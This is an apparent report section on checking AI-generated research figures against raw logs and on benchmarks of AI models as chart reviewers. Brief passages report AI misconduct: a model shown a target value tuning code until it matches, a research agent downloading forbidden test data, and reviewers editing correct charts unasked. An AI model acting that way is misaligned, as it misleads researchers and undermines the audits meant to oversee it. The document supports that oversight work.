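A second script is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first script's mistakes. Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a system combines the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities worked from the same specification without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of these shared failures.

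Shared mistakes greatly weaken the comparison. Suppose each script has a 5% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, both scripts are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and their wrong answers will usually differ. But if the second author repeats 40% of the first author's errors, the two scripts agree on a wrong answer in 2% of cases.

Two scripts by the same AI model are likely to share mistakes, because the model tends to interpret an ambiguous request the same way each time. For example, "Plot the share of requests obeyed" doesn't specify how to handle 100 missing requests or a line that appears twice. It is unclear how often plotting scripts share mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier research on model-written code mostly measured the correctness and variety of programs, which doesn't show whether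 they fail together.

The auditor can reduce the risk by settling the ambiguous points in writing first. Whoever writes the second script should get the log, a description of its fields and the definition of the plotted quantity, but not the original script or its results. A model that has been shown the original result of 6.6% may adjust its code until it gets 6.6%. A different model or a person is a better choice than the original model in a new chat, and much better than the original model in the same chat. Using a different method, such as a database query instead of pandas, also helps.

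### Deleting files and altering the log

Two quicker tests show whether the existing scripts actually use the raw log. Both should be done on a copy of the project.

The deletion test involves deleting every intermediate file, including results tables, cached data and old images, then running all the scripts in order with only the code, configuration and raw logs in place. It is best done in a clean container or on another computer, because a script that contains a full path such as `/home/ana/results/rates.csv` can still read the old table outside the project copy.

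If a script stops because a file is missing, the project probably has no working code to create that file. Somebody may have made it by hand or in a notebook cell that no longer exists. If the scripts finish, the next step is to compare the new figure with the old one. In the earlier example of a stale results table, the script now has to count the verdicts in the current log, which moves the filtered-data model's last point from 10.2% to 8.2%.

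The deletion test can't find hard-coded values, because they don't depend on any file. It can also trigger a fallback to placeholder data, and the script then finishes normally and draws a plausible figure.

For the alteration test, change one verdict in the copied log. If the filtered-data model now obeys 42 of the 500 requests at step 4000 instead of 41, its last point should rise from 8.2% to 8.4% and no other point should move. That is a difference of only four pixels in the example image, so it is better to read the values from the figure object. There are several ways for the test to fail:

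- If nothing moves, delete the intermediate files and try again. A point that moves only after the deletion came from a cached table. A point that still doesn't move is probably hard-coded or a placeholder, or the script reads a different log.
- If the line labelled "Baseline" moves, the labels or the data are swapped.
- If the right point moves by the wrong amount, the calculation is wrong. In the interrupted test with 400 requests, one verdict should change the rate by 0.25 points, but a script that divides by 500 changes it by 0.2.
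- If neighbouring points move too, the script smooths the data.

Changing one verdict tests only one plotted point. An auditor can test all ten at once by changing one verdict from refusal to obedience in the first group of verdicts, two in the second, and so on up to ten in the tenth. The rates should then rise by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0 percentage points. Since each rise is different, any mix-up between plotted points will be visible.

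The alteration test can still miss lost data. A script that skips the last 50 requests but divides by 500 will still pass if the altered request is the tenth. The table compares the two tests with rerunning the original script and writing a new one.

| Fault | Rerun | Deletion | Alteration | New script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale results table | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Hard-coded values, wrong | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
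| Hard-coded values, currently right | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Division by the wrong total | Missed | Missed | Found if the auditor checks the size of the change | Found |
| Swapped labels | Missed | Missed | Found | Found if the auditor compares values by name |
| Wrong verdicts in the raw log | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Hard-coded values are worth finding even if the figure matches the logs today, because they will be wrong the next time somebody reruns the experiment.

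### Image-comparison tests

Programmers can also test automatically whether a figure has changed. pytest-mpl, an add-on for the Python testing tool pytest, draws a Matplotlib figure and compares it with a stored reference image. According to pytest-mpl's *Configuration* page, the difference is

√(mean of (a − b)²)

where a and b are the colour values of the same pixel in the two images, from 0 to 255. By default, the test fails if the result is greater than 2.

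This number depends only on how many pixels change and by how much, regardless of what they mean. In an image of 800 by 600 pixels, turning k white pixels black gives a difference of 255 × √(k / 480,000). The pixel counts in this table are rough estimates for small text.

| Change | Difference | Limit of 2 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8 in a label becomes a 6 (10 pixels) | 1.2 | Passes | Passes |
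| Two names in the legend change places (200 pixels) | 5.2 | Fails | Passes |
| The background becomes three shades darker | About 3 | Fails | Passes |

The default limit therefore rejects a barely noticeable change in the background but accepts a wrong digit. Programmers may raise the limit because different versions of Matplotlib, or of the font library FreeType, draw slightly different images. The example on pytest-mpl's *Hybrid Mode* page uses a limit of 10 for figures that vary between computers, which would accept the swapped legend.

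Some settings weaken the test further. The `remove_text` option deletes titles and tick labels before the comparison, so a figure with the wrong axis scale can pass. Without the `--mpl` option, pytest draws the figures but doesn't compare them with anything. pytest-mpl also uses an old Matplotlib style by default, so the tested image may look different from the published one.

Comparing hashes is stricter, because changing even one pixel normally changes the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But a different hash doesn't show what changed, and pytest-mpl's *Hash Comparison Mode* page warns that visual inspection becomes harder without stored images. Hashes can also change for trivial reasons, such as a Matplotlib version number stored in the file.

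Neither method can detect an error in the reference image. If someone approved a figure with the false 6.6%, the test will pass until someone corrects the figure, and then it will fail. Image comparison is good for catching accidental changes to a figure that a person has already checked. Comparing the text itself is safer for labels. After `fig.canvas.draw()`, `fig.findobj(matplotlib.text.Text)` returns every text element in the figure, and a script can compare their contents exactly.

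### Records to keep

Regeneration depends on knowing which log and which code produced the figure. Many projects don't release enough to establish this, and Ding and colleagues found execution traces to be much rarer than code among automated research systems. A plotting script can store the most important records in the image file:

```python
import hashlib
import subprocess

with open("logs/eval.jsonl", "rb") as f:
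    log_hash = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
commit = subprocess.check_output(
    ["git", "describe", "--always", "--dirty", "--abbrev=40"],
    text=True).strip()

fig.savefig("rates.png", metadata={
    "Source": run_id,
    "Comment": f"code {commit}, log {log_hash}"})
```

The run identifier names the experiment, and the hash identifies the exact contents of the log, so changing a single verdict changes the hash. The Git commit identifies the saved version of the code. If the code has changed since that commit, the `--dirty` option adds a warning to the commit identifier, because the saved version may not be the one that drew the figure. The option doesn't detect new files that haven't been added to Git.

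An auditor can read the records in a PNG figure's metadata in Python with `PIL.Image.open("rates.png").info`. Converting the image can remove them, so they should also be saved in a text file beside the figure, with the random seed and the version of every software package. Pimentel and colleagues recommend fixing the package versions, testing them in a clean environment, and rerunning notebooks from top to bottom before sharing them.

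A hash of the log is most useful if the test program records it as soon as the run ends, because the auditor can then detect any later change to the log. It can't show that the log is genuine or that it belongs to the right experiment.

### Linking reported numbers to code

Some automated research systems keep such records for every number they report. An early example is data-to-paper, which Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (*NEJM AI*). Its AI agents take a dataset, write and run the analysis code, and write a paper. In the finished paper, a reader can click on a number in the text and follow links to the formula behind it, the table it came from, the output file behind the table, and the lines of code that produced the file. The system also logs every step, so a user can replay the run and get the same paper.

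The links show where a number came from, but the code at the end of the chain can still be wrong. On two simple datasets, 8 of 10 papers had no major errors, and the tables in all 10 correctly represented the analysis results. On a harder dataset about infections in healthcare workers, the system merged two files or combined time intervals incorrectly. Links would have led a reader to the faulty code, but the reader would still have had to recognise the error. Ifargan and colleagues added the links after these tests and didn't measure whether they help people find errors. The system used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and produced only text and tables. For a figure, the equivalent would be a link from each plotted point to its row in the results table and its lines in the log.

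Nguyen and Bagci (2026) extend the idea to figures in *SCIENTIST CREW*. In their system, ScientistCrew, an agent writes a "recipe" for each number, a short Python script that calculates it from the raw results without rounding. The system rejects recipes that hard-code the answer, draws the figures from the recipes, and reruns a recipe whenever an agent edits text that uses its number. It can recompute 926 numbers in one of its papers this way.

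Two people checked 260 numbers in two ScientistCrew papers and found no errors. They found one error among 358 numbers in three papers by a single AI agent, which produced about a ninetieth as much output text on the tasks that both systems attempted. With so few errors, the audit can't show how much the recipes helped. Rerunning a recipe, like rerunning any script, also repeats any mistakes in it, so a recipe that divides by the wrong total will give the same wrong answer each time.

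### Checking that the experiment matches the claim

A figure can match its log and still misdescribe the experiment. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how their system XCIENTIST was supposed to improve a traffic-forecasting model, Graph WaveNet, by adding a correction to its predictions. The first version of the code replaced Graph WaveNet altogether. If a chart had labelled that result "Graph WaveNet with correction", recomputing the value from the log would have confirmed the number without revealing the error. An auditor would have to compare the code that ran with the description of the method to find it.

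Wang and colleagues call an unresolved mismatch of this kind "claim drift". They audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks, checking whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Their drift rate is

(confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

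XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the nine combinations of task and type of check, and it was lower than every other system's rate in each combination. In the summed counts, which include a claim more than once if it needed more than one type of check, the difference came mainly from missing evidence.

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 |
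| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 |

GPT-6 Astra searched for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable claims. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and 28 remained unresolved. Only one of the mismatches was XCIENTIST's. People then reviewed 20 selected records and changed six of the labels. They changed five of those because they recovered records of completed runs that the automated audit had lacked.

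The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues evaluated their own system, each system made different claims, and the audit didn't test which of XCIENTIST's features explained the difference. But the results suggest that auditors encounter missing records much more often than provable mismatches. A laboratory can prevent much of this problem by saving its complete logs, configurations and code versions.

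## How well AI models check figures

An AI model can review a figure in seconds, so a laboratory can have one check every figure in a paper. The review is useful only if the model detects most faults and does not flag correct figures. Accuracy on both counts depends on which model is used and on whether it receives only the image or also the plotting script, the data and the experiment's records.

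### The VisAudit test

In *VisAudit* (2026), Liu, Kahirov and colleagues tested seven models on 2,200 charts. They started with charts whose plotting code, data table and written summary agreed. A Mistral model then edited the code to introduce one, two or three flaws, though a fixed program produced the clipped axes. This gave 1,900 charts with ten kinds of flaw, and the researchers added 300 correct charts. The table and summary stayed correct, so a reviewer could use them to find each flaw.

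The reviewing model received the image, the script, the table and the summary. It could run Python, edit the script and look at the new image, and it decided when to stop. There were three tracks:

- **Diagnosed repair.** The instructions named the kind of flaw.
- **Autonomous repair.** The instructions said that something was wrong, but not what.
- **Open-world verification.** The chart might be flawed or correct, and the model had to decide which.

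To score a repair, a program compares properties such as titles, plotted values, legends and axis limits in the original, flawed and repaired figures. Recovery is

(properties restored) / (properties that the flaws changed)

If the flaws change four properties and the model restores three, recovery is 0.75. Only a recovery of 1 counts as a full repair. Restored text must match the original except for capitals and spacing, so a correct title in different words fails. For a clipped axis, the new limits need only cover the required range. A separate preservation score measures whether the model left everything else unchanged.

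The table shows the share of flawed charts that each model fully repaired, and the share of correct charts whose code it left alone.

| Model | Repaired, flaw named | Repaired unaided | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 32.7% |
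| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 33.0% |

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully repaired 47.4% of the charts unaided and 68.0% when told what was wrong, so some of its unaided failures came from the repair and not the diagnosis. An auditor mainly needs the diagnosis, and dividing the first figure by the second suggests, very roughly, that Gemini found every flaw in 70% of the charts it was able to repair. The same calculation gives 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

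Most of the flawed charts had two or three flaws, and a full repair had to fix them all. Gemini repaired 60.5% of the charts with one flaw and 39.7% of those with three.

The models also edited many charts that needed no repair. Qwen3-VL was the best at leaving correct charts alone but second to last at unaided repair. A model that never edited anything would get 100% in the last column. Some edits did no harm, but depending on the model, the edits changed at least one property in 12% to 49% of the correct charts.

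Unnecessary edits would matter more in practice than in the test, where only 14% of the open-world charts were correct. If a laboratory had 100 figures and 90 were correct, Gemini would edit about 32 of the correct ones and fully repair about five of the ten flawed ones, at the rates in the open-world track.

### Which flaws the models repaired

This table averages the seven models' full-repair rates on charts with a single flaw. Liu and colleagues call the clipped axis "axis truncation", but in their test the altered limit hides at least one data value.

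| Flaw | Flaw named | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong axis label | 66% | 65% |
| Two series with exchanged data | 79% | 65% |
| Swapped legend labels | 70% | 56% |
| Clipped axis | 75% | 56% |
| Dropped series | 78% | 55% |
| One altered value | 68% | 53% |
| Colour that contradicts the summary | 58% | 42% |
| Missing legend | 68% | 33% |
| Wrong chart type | 38% | 31% |

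For swapped legend labels, the unaided rates ranged from 32.5% for Ministral to 65% for Qwen3-VL and Mistral Large 3. The range was wider for clipped axes, from 32.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 85% for Gemma 4. Each of these rates comes from only 40 charts, so its margin of error can be as large as 15 percentage points.

The gap between repair rates with and without a hint was largest for missing legends. A human reader can usually see that a legend is missing, but the models repaired this flaw in only a third of cases without a hint. Wrong chart types were hard to repair even with a hint, perhaps partly because changing the chart type affects many properties at once.

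### Whether the models consulted the data

Liu and colleagues repeated the unaided test with two of the models, leaving out one piece of evidence at a time.

| Evidence removed | Gemma 4, fully repaired | Qwen3-VL, fully repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| Data table | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| Written summary | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Plotting script | 9.4% | 10.2% |

Removing the table made little difference, while removing the summary cut repairs by about two thirds. The models seem to have relied on the prose and hardly used the numbers.

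However, the test was partly built that way. A wrong title, colour or chart type contradicts the summary, and the table usually doesn't show what the right one was. If all combinations of flaws were equally common, about 54% of the charts would contain at least one of these three. Failing on all of those charts would by itself reduce Gemma's rate from 39.7% to about 18%, and Qwen's from 27.7% to about 13%. The actual rates were only a few points lower. The summary may also repeat numbers from the table, which would let a model check the values carefully without using the table.

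The altered values are better evidence that the models often failed to make a simple comparison. The Mistral model created this flaw by multiplying one plotted number by 0.45, 1.6 or 2.25. In the harmful-requests example, this would turn 8.2% into 3.7%, 13.1% or 18.5%, all much further from the correct value than the false 6.6%. A short script that compares the plotted values with the table should find nearly all such errors. The models repaired only 53% of them unaided, compared with 68% when the instructions named the flaw.

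Extra time didn't solve the problem. Gemma repaired 39.3% of the charts with a limit of ten actions and 39.7% with no limit.

These results probably understate what the best current models can do. Liu and colleagues tested open-weight models and inexpensive commercial ones, not the strongest available, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025. VisAudit also leaves out flaws involving log scales, smoothing or stale files. Its data table is always correct, so it doesn't test whether a model would flag a results table made from the wrong run.

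### Plots that contradict expectations

A reviewing model may also misdescribe a plot because it expects a different result. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) of Posit, a data-analysis software company, demonstrated this with a test called bluffbench.

Eleven of the tests used secretly altered versions of well-known datasets. In one, which lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of cars, the horsepower values were reversed so that more powerful cars seemed more efficient. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the data and then reported that efficiency fell with horsepower, although the plot showed it rising. Another 13 tests used invented data with familiar names. In one, students' exam scores jumped if they studied for 20 to 25 hours a week but otherwise had little to do with study time. The models described roughly 10% of the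 altered datasets correctly and 50% to 65% of the invented ones.

An inability to read plots doesn't explain these failures. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave models plots with neutral column names such as x and y. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. But when the plots showed a dataset altered so that larger diamonds cost less, none of the three models ever reported that pattern.

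Altman and Couch tried several remedies, none of which helped with the altered datasets:

- **A memo.** The model first described only the visible shapes, ignoring the axis labels and what it knew about the subject. This raised accuracy on the invented data to 92%.
- **Extended thinking.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a memo and also had extra room to reason. This too helped with the invented data.
- **A second model.** A separate copy of the model, without the conversation history, described the plot and passed its description on. The descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model doubted or ignored them.
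- **A prefilled answer.** The researchers put the second model's description at the start of the main model's answer. The score rose, mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text, while the main model continued to ignore it.

A similar failure could hide a swapped legend. In the harmful-requests example, the swapped figure makes filtering seem harmful, but a model that expects filtering to help might still report a benefit. A reviewer without the project's history is less likely to know which result the laboratory wants. Telling the reviewer to ignore the axis labels may improve its description of the lines, but checking the labels then requires a separate request.

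Newer models do much better on bluffbench. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 described 73% of the altered datasets correctly in June 2026, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter redirected the request to the older Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman caution that the test may have been in newer models' training data.

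In July, Posit (2026) presented a harder test, bluffbench2. It places a plot with a subtle fault, such as a stuck sensor, two swapped columns or a mixture of units, in a longer, ordinary-looking analysis session. A model gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after a question like "what do you see in the plot?" Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score, 16%.

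This time Posit does attribute the missed faults to poor vision, because the models consistently reported them when the researchers made them slightly more visible. The models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line, and were then much less likely to notice the fault. A fitted line can distract from odd points, much as a smoothed curve can hide a spike, so a reviewer should see the raw points first. The test doesn't measure how well the models perform when asked for an audit. A request to look for mixed units, for example, might produce better results than a general question.

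### Misleading design

Some faults are visible without the data, and models that see only the image can find many of them. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) presents Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts. About 70% are misleading in one or more of 12 ways, including truncated axes, inverted axes, unevenly labelled ticks and bars that don't match their printed numbers.

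OpenAI's o3 flagged 90.1% of the misleading charts. It named exactly the right faults in 58.8% of them, the best result of any model. But 13.4% of the charts it flagged were sound, and these made up roughly 30% of all the sound charts. At that rate, about three quarters of its warnings would be false in a collection where one chart in ten is misleading.

Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on Misviz. In 14 of them, the model misapplied the definition of a fault, for example by reporting two vertical axes because a chart had two lines. In ten, it misjudged the size of an element such as a bar or a pie slice. A model has to judge sizes correctly to catch bars drawn at the wrong height, like those in the GPT-5 launch charts. Some of the other errors may reflect uncertain labels, since the human annotators agreed only moderately about which faults a chart had. GPT-4.1 is also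 an old model by now.

The researchers also wrote a linter, a program that applies fixed rules to the positions and labels of an axis's ticks. They tested it on artificial charts for which they had the exact tick data, and 99.7% of its warnings were correct. It found only 52.2% of the misleading charts, because its rules cover six of the 12 faults. On images of real charts, where another model had to extract the ticks, it found 20.4% of the misleading charts.

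*Automated Visualization Makeovers with LLMs* (Gangwar, Selby and Vollmer, 2025) reported similar strengths and weaknesses in an earlier and much smaller test, which used GPT-4o to look for 12 kinds of fault in 72 artificial charts. GPT-4o made no mistakes about axes that didn't start at zero, but its F1 score was 0.74 for missing or inadequate labels and legends and 0.46 for poor colours. The researchers made only six charts for each kind of fault, so even the perfect score is weak evidence. Their system doesn't use the underlying data, so it can't detect a wrong value that looks plausible.

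### Validation that stops at appearance

Some chart-making systems include a reviewing model. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan, May 2026) describes one that uses the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write and check charts. The model proposes a chart for a public dataset and writes the code, then inspects the image and code for serious problems. If it finds any, the system rewrites the code, up to three times.

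The system discarded 725 of 2,228 proposed charts (33%) because they still had serious problems after the third correction. The most common problems were low contrast, overlapping marks, unreadable axes and unclear legends. Poličar and colleagues spot-checked the charts but don't report how many faulty ones the checker accepted or how many good ones it rejected.

The checker looks for unreadable or unsuitable charts, and Poličar and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee correct data. Ding and colleagues criticise the system because it never recalculates the plotted values from the data. The false 6.6% would probably pass. Anyone who sees "validated" beside a chart should therefore ask what the validation covered.

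Poličar and colleagues also used their charts to test how well 16 models read images. The best model answered 94% of all questions correctly. The top score was above 99% on questions about a chart's basic elements and 92% on questions that required reading a value. Another model graded the answers and accepted approximate values. A model also wrote the questions and reference answers, some of which may be faulty, so these percentages are approximate.

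### Audits with the full record

A reviewing model does much better when it can search a well-organised record of the experiment. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every request, report and version of the code. Separate audit agents can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

The researchers tested the audit agents on a project that classified variable stars. They took 50 claims from the system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An audit agent using GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model probably flagged very few without the records.

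How the records were organised also mattered. GPT-5.6-Sol found fewer altered claims when it audited two other systems, even though it had their records as well. In one report, the data coverage figure had been altered from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The relevant summary didn't contain the true figure, only a pointer to another file that did.

Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had an audit agent and the saved records. The people with the agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error, while the other group reported 21, of which one matched. The remaining reports may include real errors that nobody had planted. Four people per group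 is a very small sample, and the study can't separate the benefit of the agent from the benefit of the records.

An audit agent also found an error nobody had planted. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the research system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the later work. A plot of the original results could have matched its log and still overstated the model's accuracy.

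These experiments tested written claims, not figures, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. But tracing a number in a report to its source is much the same task as tracing a plotted point to the raw log.

### Can an unreliable chart reader certify a figure?

Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that a model that hallucinates when reading charts can't certify the charts that models produce. They cite tests in which models invented answers to questions about information the chart didn't contain. If a model may misread a correct figure or overlook a wrong one, its approval is poor evidence that the figure is faithful to its data.

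Suppose a model reviews the harmful-requests figure from the image alone and reads each of its ten values with 92% accuracy. If the errors are independent, it would misread at least one value in about 57% of its reviews. A person who glances at the model's readings may not notice the errors. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) notes that users can easily spot a missing row or column in an extracted table but have much more trouble detecting wrong values.

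An unreliable model can still be useful for finding possible errors in a figure. If it reads the last point as 6.6% and the table has 8.2%, a person can check that point in a few seconds. False alarms therefore do little harm, as long as a person confirms each error before the model edits the figure. A check that flags no errors is much less informative, because the model may have missed some.

A reviewing model that has the plotting script can also write code that extracts the exact values from the figure object and compares them with the table. If the comparison is done correctly, its result doesn't depend on how well the model reads images. Tonglet and colleagues' linter was reliable only when it had the exact tick data.

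Ding and colleagues survey evidence that models give higher scores to text they recognise as their own, and that a panel of models reduces this bias only to the extent that its members differ. They consider an outside check, such as an executable test, the best way to make a verdict independent of the model.

A model that can compare plotted values with the source table doesn't always do so. The models in VisAudit had the tools and data for this comparison, yet they often left altered values unrepaired. It is therefore safer to ask the model explicitly to print the plotted value, the table value and the difference for every point. VisAudit's instructions didn't include this request, so the benchmark doesn't show how much it would help.

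The comparison can repeat a mistake from the plotting script unless someone writes the comparison code independently. It also can't replace inspecting the image, and it may not be possible if the auditor has only a published picture.

*MM-ReportBench* (2026), a benchmark for reports that models write from tables, evaluates a chart using its source table and original specification if confidence in the values extracted from the chart is below 0.8. If neither is available, it marks the chart as "uncertain" and leaves it out of the score. Similarly, a reviewing model could report that it couldn't verify a figure, which is more useful than guessing.

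The choice of reviewing model can also change the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess a sample of the agent-written papers in their study, and it passed twice as many as the official judge did.

A laboratory can test its own reviewer by planting errors, as Liu et al. and Queen et al. did. It could take 40 figures that a person has already checked, swap a legend, clip an axis or change a value in 20 of them, and leave the other 20 unchanged. The reviewer should get the same files and instructions as in a real audit. If it finds all 20 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors like these could still be as high as 14%. The 20 unchanged figures show how often it raises false alarms.
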